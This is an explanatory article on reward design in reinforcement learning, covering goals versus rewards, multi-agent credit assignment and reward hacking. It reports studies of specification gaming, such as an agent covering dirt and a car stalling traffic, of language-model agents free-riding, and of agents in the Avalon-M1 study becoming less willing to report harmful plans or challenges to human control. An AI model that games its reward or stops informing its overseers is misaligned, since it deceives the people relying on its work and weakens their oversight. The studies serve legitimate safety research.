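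These comparisons change the learning algorithm as well as the form of the goal, and some of the goals took as much design as a reward. In Connector, the goal was zero distance between each agent and its target. In a task with a locked door, the goal was a progress score that combined the distance from the key to the door with the distance from the agent to its destination. Some of the "dense" rewards were almost sparse. In the grid-world tasks, PPO received a reward of 1 for success and lost 0.01 for each step and each collision, and its final performance was equally good without the penalties.

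Osman and colleagues also tried seven rewards and seven goals across Connector and a StarCraft-style battle. Performance varied much more between the rewards than between the goals, and they conclude that goals need less careful design. But agents received the sparsest Connector reward only when all of them were connected at once, while every Connector goal used a quantity that changed with partial progress, such as the share of agents connected. The experiment doesn't show how carefully a goal would need to be designed without information about partial progress.

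### What a goal state leaves out

A goal state describes how an episode should end. Suppose the floor in cell 3 of the corridor is wet and there is a longer, dry route to cell 5. Both routes end in cell 5, so the goal doesn't distinguish between them, and an agent that tries to arrive early will take the wet one. If the robot would still be wet at the end, the designer can add "the robot is dry" to the goal. Adding conditions like this doesn't help with harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as frightening a passer-by.

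A goal also doesn't specify how to trade one aim against another. If the agent can't arrive both dry and on time, a goal that requires both gives it no reason to prefer one failure to the other. A complete goal state, by contrast, specifies too much. The full-observation goal in the 2s3z battle, for example, included details irrelevant to winning. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to state as goals.

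Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, prove that some behaviours can be made optimal by a reward but not by a goal. They define a goal as a list of facts that must be true at the end, and the best plan as the shortest one that makes them true, so no goal can make an unnecessary detour optimal. Their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes the detour optimal only because it makes every behaviour optimal. If the episode ends when the detour is complete, a more useful reward would be 0 for each step along the detour and −1 for any other step, so that only the detour avoids a penalty. But the designer would have to know the route to write this reward, and specifying a goal is meant to avoid that.

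### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state also cannot express every task. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state.

To make this concrete, suppose a robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B and turns on a red or a blue lamp at each visit. It should always use one colour in A and the other in B, but either arrangement is fine. Let A_red be the total discounted reward from room A if the robot always chooses red there, and define the other totals in the same way. Then

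(A_red + B_blue) + (A_blue + B_red) = (A_red + B_red) + (A_blue + B_blue).

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. The designer can still make one acceptable policy optimal by rewarding red in A and blue in B, but that reward doesn't leave the agent free to choose the other acceptable policy.

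Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

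Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three practical kinds of task that ordinary rewards usually can't express.

- With several aims, a single reward can only add them up with fixed weights. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two aims. A designer who judges a plan by its weaker score prefers the third, but no pair of positive weights puts it first.
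- A cautious designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An ordinary agent takes the gamble, because its average is 5.5. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, no new reward can build in the standard forms of caution for every possible sequence of states and actions.
- The instruction "always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, even if it never does it. In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. In another environment the list may be wrong.

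They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and so the ranking of the others matters. If the reward only had to make the right policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

### Adding memory or logic

Some of these limits disappear if the state includes a memory of past events, as it has to for a one-shot reward. If the robot's state includes the colour of the last lamp it turned on, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for choosing a different colour each time, which makes both acceptable arrangements optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that follow-up work to Abel and colleagues' paper resolved a counterexample similarly, by constructing a new state. Memory can also help with caution,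 because whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has already collected.

Another approach is to write the task as a logical formula. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can require the agent never to enter cell 3 and eventually to reach cell 5. The formula can therefore constrain the route as well as the destination. But it is either satisfied or not, so by itself it doesn't specify how much of one aim to give up for another. It also describes only what happens. Skalse and Abate note that requirements about what remains possible, such as being able to return, need a different system, like computation tree logic.

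*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 such languages by what they can express. It notes that many methods for learning a reward from data assume that an ordinary reward can express the objective.

### How well people write goals and rewards

A more expressive language helps only if people can use it correctly. Rani and colleagues tested how well people without AI expertise could use goals and rewards in three simple tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and charge its battery.

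Fifteen participants watched videos of the desired behaviour and wrote both a goal and a reward for each task. For a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they gave scores to combinations of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Participants did much worse with goals than with rewards, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down.

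The researchers then ran two follow-up studies. In one, the videos showed when each fact stopped being true. In the other, participants scored facts alone, without actions, and did only the suitcase task.

| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos showing facts becoming false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

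The low score for goals in the main study therefore seems to come largely from how the videos presented the facts. The follow-ups were too small to show that people are equally good at both.

The scoring also favoured rewards. A goal with a missing fact counted as wrong, but a reward counted as correct if it made the behaviour in the video optimal, even if it made other behaviours optimal too. Such loose rewards made up 8.9% of the answers in the main study, so removing them would narrow the gap but not close it.

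Another 15 participants saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People still preferred goals. In the main study, 86.7% of those writing specifications found goals easier. Participants rated the mental workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and took about 80% longer to write a reward than a goal.

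The tasks were small enough for participants to see every relevant fact, each action had a predictable result, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. Participants therefore had little opportunity to make some of the most damaging mistakes in reward design, such as offering a bonus that an agent can collect again and again.

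## Should agents that work together share one reward or each have their own?

The StarCraft agents in the last section all had the same goal state. When agents that work together learn from rewards instead, the designer can give every agent the group's total or compute a separate reward for each one. Sharing the total gives the agents a common interest, but each agent has to learn which part of the total its own actions caused. Separate rewards are often easier to learn from, but an agent can sometimes get more reward by getting in another agent's way.

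### Shared, individual and difference rewards

Suppose agents A and B collect items in a warehouse, and in one episode A collects three and B collects none. With a shared reward, both agents get the group's total of 3. With individual rewards, each agent gets the number of items it collected, so A gets 3 and B gets 0.

An agent's difference reward is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent. If agent A collects three items and agent B collects none, the group scores 3. It would have scored 0 without A and 3 without B, so A gets 3 and B gets 0, the same as with individual rewards.

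The two match here only because B couldn't have reached A's items. If B would have collected one of them without A there, A's difference reward would be 2.

Now suppose B is about to pick up an item worth 2. A can take that item first or fetch an item worth 1 that B has no time to reach. Neither agent has time for more than one item.

| A's choice | Group's total | A's shared reward | A's individual reward | A's difference reward |
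|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the other item | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Take B's item | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under the individual reward, A gains by taking B's item, even though the group is worse off. The other two rewards favour the choice that is better for the group.

They always agree in this way, because the group's score without A doesn't depend on what A does. Subtracting it lowers A's reward by the same amount for every action, so the best action stays the same. The proof for potential-based shaping uses the same idea.

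*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) calls shared rewards "global" and individual rewards "local", and says that local rewards often promote competition. The paper's simulated robots carry pellets through a narrow tunnel. In the global version, all the robots share the reward for picking up or delivering a pellet, but each robot still has its own reward for moving in the right direction and its own penalty for collisions.

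A difference reward is harder to compute than the other two, because the designer has to know what would have happened without the agent. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes an older alternative, the aristocrat utility, which Wolpert and Tumer introduced in 2001. It takes the group's score and subtracts the average score the group would get if the agent chose its action again and the others kept theirs. If A takes each option half the time, that average is 2.5, so A gets 0.5 for fetching the other item and −0.5 for taking B's.

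### Noise and free-riding

A shared reward also depends on what everyone else does. Suppose each agent collects one item half the time, at random. When an agent collects an item, the total rises by 1, but its teammates' combined count also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one teammate, 1.4 for eight and about 5 for 99. The number of episodes an agent needs to detect its own effect grows in proportion to the number of teammates. A difference reward removes this noise if the agents don't affect each other's results.

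Agents may also have a reason to let others do the work, which economists call free-riding. Suppose five agents split an item's value of 1 equally, but the agent that carries it loses 0.3 for the energy it uses. The carrier's share is only 0.2, so it does better by leaving the item, although the group would gain 0.7 if it carried it. This incentive disappears if every agent's reward is the group's total value minus the group's total energy penalties.

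An agent can still learn to do nothing under a fully shared reward, even though it has no incentive to be idle. If its teammate is already competent, an agent that is still learning may get in the way when it tries new actions, which lowers the reward for both. When the teammate succeeds alone, training also reinforces the agent's idleness.

### Adding up the results is also a choice

A shared reward requires a rule for combining the agents' results into one number. The usual rule is to add them, which means that one agent's gain makes up for an equal loss to another.

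The last section's example of one agent with two aims also applies to two agents. Suppose they can reach three outcomes, (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), where the numbers are their scores. Maximising the lower score picks (4, 4), but maximising a weighted sum never does. If the weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so the weighted sum is at least 5 for one of the unequal outcomes and only 4 for (4, 4).

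The designer also has to decide whether to take the minimum of the agents' scores in each episode or of their long-run averages. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each agent an average of 5, which is better than (4, 4) if the designer compares long-run averages. It is worse if the minimum is taken in each episode, because the lower score is always 0.

Rewarding the lower of the two agents' scores at each step would be a mistake. If the agents score on alternate steps, the lower score is always 0, even though both agents do equally well overall. The designer can instead give the lower total as a reward at the end of the episode, or reward each rise in the lower total as it happens. The second option gives earlier feedback, but the state then has to include both totals.

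The minimum also has a drawback, because it treats (4, 4) and (4, 100) as equally good. A compromise is to add the square roots of the scores. The sum is about 3.16 for (10, 0) and 4 for (4, 4), so (4, 4) ranks higher, but the group's reward still rises when the better-off agent improves.

### When it matters who gets the reward

In some tasks, sharing the reward makes little difference. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a video game in which players shoot descending aliens. In one set of runs, each agent got a reward for its own results, and in the other, both got the sum of their rewards. They used five random seeds for each algorithm.

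The two rewards led to similar performance, whether the algorithms used both players' actions to estimate the value of a situation or treated the other player as part of the environment.

The agents had little reason to coordinate in this task. Lee and colleagues point out that the players can move past each other without being blocked, and that each can learn a good policy just by maximising its own reward. With only two players, the shared reward also contained little noise.

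The result was very different in a task where one agent had to do preparatory work before the other could succeed. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used Overcooked, a cooking game. A counter separated two chefs, so one had to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. Delivering a three-onion soup earned a reward of 20, which the chefs always split equally.

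The chefs also got smaller rewards along the way, such as 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. In one version, these went to the chef who performed the action, while in the other, the chefs split them equally. The group's total was the same in both versions, and each chef learned from its own reward.

Over five runs, the chefs averaged a return of 65.6 when they shared the smaller rewards and 0.4 when they didn't. Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with a reward that a language model had helped to design. When the chef who put an ingredient in the pot got all the credit for placing it, the return again fell to 0.4, a drop of 67.7. The number of useful ingredients placed per episode fell from 13.8 to 2.1.

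The chef supplying the ingredients would still get a reward of 10 for each successful delivery, but the chefs almost never reached a delivery by chance. Their average return was 0 when deliveries were the only source of reward. Without a share of the smaller rewards, the supplier had nothing to learn from early in training.

Individual shaping can also separate agents that need to work together. In another of Urgun and Gungor's tasks, two agents had to reach a piece of food together to collect it. A hand-written reward encouraged each agent to approach its nearest food, even when this took the pair further from food they could both reach soon.

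Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, explain how a shared reward can help an agent learn a supporting role. Suppose one place has a switch, and an agent can collect a reward at another place after someone has used the switch. An agent that earns only its own rewards gets nothing for going to the switch. If it shares rewards with a teammate, it gets half of what the teammate collects while it is at the switch.

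In a test with two useless places added, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward for one agent, while a team of two earned 66.5% of the best possible reward for two. Larger teams brought diminishing returns, and their agents learned nearly the same value for every action.

Small teams, of two and four agents, also earned the most in a game where agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow. In the team of four, two agents cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch.

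In a third game, each agent carried food and water and earned a reward when the lower of its two stocks rose, so an agent that was short of water got no reward for collecting more food. An agent on its own never learned to collect both. Teams of two to four, which shared resources as well as rewards, did best.

Radke and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the decline in larger teams. They divide the team's reward by the number of agents, so as the team grows, the reward approaches a fixed average and each agent's effect on it shrinks. An algorithm that rescales its rewards could offset this shrinking but would still have to deal with the noise from the other agents.

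The experiments don't show that sharing rewards is better than keeping them separate, because adding a teammate also meant there was another agent to do the work. Two agents can divide a job that a single agent has to do by going back and forth. A fairer test would compare two agents with shared rewards to two agents with individual rewards in the same environment.

### When one language model stops contributing

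Researchers now also train teams of language models with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) classified 84 papers and systems. Of these, 15 used a mixture of rewards, 10 used shared rewards and 4 used individual rewards. Most of the others had no reward to classify or used a different type. Zhang selected the papers and systems by hand, so the counts don't represent the whole field.

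In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two agents that solve maths problems by taking turns. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations. An existing training method, ReMA, gives every turn the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers call this a "lazy agent". To measure each agent's influence, they hid one of its turns from the model and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. The second agent's influence fell almost to zero as training continued.

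The pair scored 75.0% on a set of 500 maths problems before training and 74.4% afterwards. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of this apparent free-riding to ReMA's learning algorithm, which divides the update from each attempt by the number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn in the shorter attempt gets twice as much weight. Attempts with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter, so training favoured them.

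Their formula doesn't support their other claim, that the division favours short attempts when both attempts fail. A short failure also gets a larger update, which lowers its probability more than a long failure's. The preference for short attempts must therefore come from the successful ones.

The paper's own method removes the division and adds a reward for influencing the next turn. It also rewards the second agent for discarding its earlier work when starting over helps. The next table shows average scores on seven sets of maths problems for two sizes of model.

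| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA, with two agents | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| The new method, with two agents | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents trained with ReMA did worse than one agent working alone, but the new method did better than both. On one set of olympiad problems, the smaller model's score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when the researchers put the division back, and to 45.3% when they removed the reward for influence. The algorithm was therefore only part of the problem. A weakness of rewarding influence is that a misleading turn can influence the next one as much as a helpful turn does.

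### Estimating each agent's contribution

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a form of difference reward for language models. A planner divides a question into subtasks and gives them to workers, which can use tools such as web search. If the final answer is right, every agent gets a shared reward of 1. Each worker also gets a reward equal to the result with its contribution minus the result with that contribution removed. The planner gets a reward based on the average of its workers' positive contributions, and there is a further reward for using tools correctly.

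With this mixture, the agents averaged 32.56 on four sets of questions. Agents trained with an earlier method that used only a shared reward averaged 30.81. The improvement ranged from 0.19 to 3.76 points across the four sets. Since the new method also rewarded correct tool use, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the difference reward.

Removing one agent at a time can also give odd results. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0. If each finds half of what the planner needs, removing either one ruins the answer, so both get 1. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all possible groups of teammates and gives each worker 0.5 in both cases. Computing it exactly requires far more tests, so *Who Deserves the Reward?* removes one worker at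 a time instead.

COSAC estimates each agent's contribution without extra tests. It is for teams whose agents act in a fixed order, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. The team makes a batch of attempts and gets one reward for each. COSAC then fits a simple model that predicts the team's reward by adding up a score for each agent's action.

The algorithm assigns credit to an agent by comparing the predicted reward after the agent's actual choice with the average predicted reward across the choices it could have made. Later agents react to earlier ones, so the algorithm also samples how they would respond to each choice.

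Deshmukh and colleagues first tested this on small artificial problems where they could calculate each agent's true contribution. They measured regret, the reward the team misses while learning. With two agents, giving everyone the same credit worked slightly better, with a regret of 0.116 compared with 0.125 for COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC did better, with a regret of 0.102 compared with 0.125 for equal credit. These results fit the idea that noise from teammates matters more in larger groups.

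They then trained four small language models to answer science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The team's reward combined individual correctness and correct consensus. The researchers compared three mixtures of the two, using ten questions.

| Reward | Average during training, equal credit | Average during training, COSAC | End of training, equal credit | End of training, COSAC |
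|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Half of each | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness only | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC's advantage was larger when the reward depended on consensus. With individual correctness alone, equal credit finished slightly higher, though the difference was within the margin of error. The rows measure different things, so the scores don't show which mixture produced the best answers.

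In a programming task, COSAC reduced regret by 61% compared with giving each agent equal credit. But one of the ten problems accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so the main benefit was faster learning.

Inaccurate credit can be worse than equal credit. In one test, two agents earned 1 if their numbers were both odd or both even, and lost 1 otherwise. Whether an odd number is a good choice depends entirely on what the other agent chooses, so adding up separate scores for each agent's choice can't predict the reward. COSAC's regret was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for equal credit. COSAC's regret fell to 0.084 when the researchers let the model score pairs of choices, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the team.

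### Avalon-M1: one reward for nine agents

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), from the company General Reasoning, is the largest test of a shared reward covered here. It trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All run on the same model but have different instructions and see different information. They communicate through a message board and share files.

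Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and research tasks. The organisation made 16 attempts at each task. For each attempt, the algorithm added up the rewards of all the agents and compared the total with the average across the 16 attempts. If the total was above average, everything the agents had written in that attempt became more likely, including the work of agents that had contributed nothing, and if it was below average, everything became less likely.

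Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Working in parallel helped only if it earned more before time ran out. The researchers also penalised organisations for hiring fewer agents than their budget allowed, which partly determined the size of the group.

The average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. This average includes the model working alone and in organisations of different sizes. After training, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16.

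Some of that gain comes from doing more work. The researchers therefore compared the organisation with a single agent that had to write as much text as the whole organisation. They also compared it with eight agents that worked separately, with the same model choosing the best answer.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation with eight specialists | Single agent, same amount of text | Eight separate agents |
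|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (searching for information) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, letting that agent write more produced about four fifths of the same gain. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed. It reached similar average scores in about a third of the time taken by the single agent that wrote the same amount, and in just over half the time taken by the separate agents. Organisations did not help on the coding benchmarks overall, although a group with two specialists beat a single agent on some of them.

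Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model with per-agent rewards, so their results show that a shared reward can be enough to train a useful organisation, but not that it works better than separate rewards. They also did not train a comparison model only as a single agent with the same computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning to work together.

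The method also needed a lot of data to average out the noise. Each update used at least 200 groups of attempts, and as many as 900 later in training. The researchers are unsure whether the method would work with hundreds of agents. Another AI company, Moonshot, avoided the problem in its Kimi K2.5 model by training only the agent that coordinates the others.

### The roles that emerged

During training, the organisations changed how they divided their work. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did much of the building themselves and spent 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The others read a lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's.

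Early in training, 71% of opening plans for these projects divided the program into parts for different agents to write, but by the end 36% did. The share of plans in which one agent wrote most of the program while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Among organisations in general, the share that included at least one review rose from 40% to 67%.

The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to about 60%. This is expected under a shared reward, because each agent benefits from its teammates' progress. But the researchers had set up the chief executive's role in advance, and the model had already learned from human writing about companies, so the results don't show that agents would invent such organisations from nothing.

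The agents' willingness to help did not extend to every situation. They also played games in which each could protect its own payoff. In one, eight agents chose between hunting a stag, which succeeded only if at least six took part, and hunting a hare, which guaranteed a smaller reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward more often, but not self-interest.

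In another game, agents could keep their tokens or contribute them to a common pool. They contributed 81% of their tokens halfway through training, 31% at step 150, and about 50% by the end. When they could punish those who didn't contribute, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Zarov and colleagues also tested the agents in three situations where they could take part in something harmful or report it to humans. They ran each test 30 times at ten points between steps 50 and 200 of training.

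| Situation | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could remove a human committee's control | No agent did so | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Engineers had to sign a falsified safety report | At least 99% refused at every point | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents were planning a cyberattack | No agent being tested joined in | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

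Reporting fell sharply and stayed low in the first and third situations. In the second, it recovered to 68% at step 190, and the difference between the start and end of training was not statistically significant.

The agents usually still recognised that something was wrong. In the cyberattack test, at least one agent considered alerting humans in 97% or more of the runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200. The researchers had to change the model playing the attackers from step 186, so the last few results aren't fully comparable with earlier ones, but reporting had almost disappeared before then.

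Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. Agents earned rewards for the organisation's results and would not have earned more by contacting someone outside it. But the researchers did not isolate the cause. Training a single agent only to complete tasks might have had the same effect, in which case the shared reward would not be the cause. The researchers plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to humans.

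## When does a proxy reward lead away from what was intended?

Most training rewards, like Avalon-M1's, leave out part of what the designer wants, often because the designer can't measure all of it. The agent learns from a proxy, such as a sensor reading or the number of tests a program passes. The true reward is the one that would measure what the designer actually wants. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, happens when an agent raises the proxy through behaviour that does badly on the true reward.

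### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it can never make the true result worse.

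Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen's value of 1 can never outweigh a difference in how many of the other rooms are cleaned.

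A proxy can also ignore differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together have a proxy return of 2, compared with 1 for the kitchen, but are worth only 2.5.

These results assume that the robot picks a definite set of rooms. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. We can see this by comparing two policies, again with each room worth 1.

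| Policy | Proxy return (attic and bedroom) | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin, and clean the attic on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A proxy reward is unhackable if a policy change that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies in any environment, this holds in only two cases. Either the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, as a scaled or potential-shaped copy would, or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy has the same return under it.

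The reason is that an agent can change its behaviour by tiny amounts. If a proxy never reverses the true ranking but still differs from it, there must be two policies that tie under one reward and not under the other. In the example, cleaning the kitchen and doing nothing both have a proxy return of 0, but cleaning the kitchen has a true return of 1. If the idle robot is given a 1% chance of cleaning the attic, its proxy return rises to 0.01, above that of cleaning the kitchen, while its true return is still far below 1. Only a proxy that gives every policy the same return rules out such a reversal.

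It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that almost always take the same action in each state, because both sets still allow tiny changes to a policy. It can help to consider only a finite set, such as all the policies in a small environment that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies in a finite set don't all behave the same way, any true reward has an unhackable proxy over that set that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, though the designer still has to find that proxy.

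A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. The corridor's distance-based reward and its reward for every step at the goal rank the coin toss described earlier differently, so each is hackable as a proxy for the other. But both have the same optimal behaviour, so an agent that fully optimises one also optimises the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and doesn't account for how likely the agent is to find the harmful behaviour.

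The definition also doesn't specify the size of the loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that most theory about misspecified goals doesn't separate disappointing results from catastrophic ones. They compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase has done worse than no robot, but the result isn't catastrophic. They therefore measure the loss against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

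### Delivering dirt or covering it

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a small environment in which the proxy deliberately differs from the aim. A 5 × 5 grid contains four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and deliver it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. For the proxy, a sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The count excludes the bin, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each delivery.

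During training, the agent receives the change in the sensor's count at each step, plus a shaping reward based on distance. Vacuuming and covering both raise the count by 1 immediately. But the agent can carry only one unit of dirt and has to visit the bin before it can vacuum up another, so covering is quicker and discounting favours it.

Osei first ran two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt made no deliveries and the one that delivered it averaged 3.6, but their average sensor counts were nearly the same, at 24 and 23.9.

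Osei then trained two agents in one fixed layout. The second, "corrected" agent had the same reward as the first, plus a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end of the episode.

| | Proxy-only agent | Corrected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest cleaning | None described | Half of each training batch |

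The penalty measures the gap exactly. Call the number of units the agent covered, plus any unit it still holds at the end, the cost. Then

gain in sensor count = deliveries + cost.

Each unit of dirt that the agent vacuums or covers adds 1 to both sides. On the right side, it counts as a delivery if it reaches the bin and as a cost if it doesn't. Dirt the agent never touches adds nothing to either side.

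Osei checked this identity on both agents, but the figures don't quite fit the rest of the results. For the corrected agent, the sum is 3 = 2 + 1. The agent covered nothing, so the 1 must be a unit it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes its policy as free of such behaviour. It may have run out of time. For the proxy-only agent, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, but a rise from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3. The numbers would fit if the agent covered two units, picked up a third and kept it, which would make the sum 3 = 0 + 3.

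By the same identity, if we ignore discounting and shaping, the corrected agent's total reward is the gain in the sensor's count minus twice the cost, which equals deliveries minus cost. The designer has therefore rebuilt the true reward from the sensor and a list of ways to cheat, even though the agent never receives that reward directly. This is possible because the grid allows only two ways to cheat and Osei knew both.

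The experiment doesn't show that the penalty alone caused the improvement, because Osei describes the demonstrations only as part of the corrected agent's training, and that agent also trained for 60% more episodes. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a great deal. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. A fairer comparison would include one agent with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, both trained for the same time. It would also use several layouts, since the results for the trained agents come from one.

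### Larger networks and sudden drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed proxy more. It used nine proxies, with three kinds of flaws, across four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid.

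| Kind of flaw | Example from the traffic task | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right aims with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different measure of the same idea | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: the right measure over too small an area or time | Speed only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

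The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly at the size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could join, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car stayed where it was.

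Increasing capability in ways other than size also reduced the true reward. Longer training did so in Riverraid, and more precise control of the cars did so in traffic. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in the behaviour of trained agents, so a proxy that usually agrees with the designer's aim can still fail.

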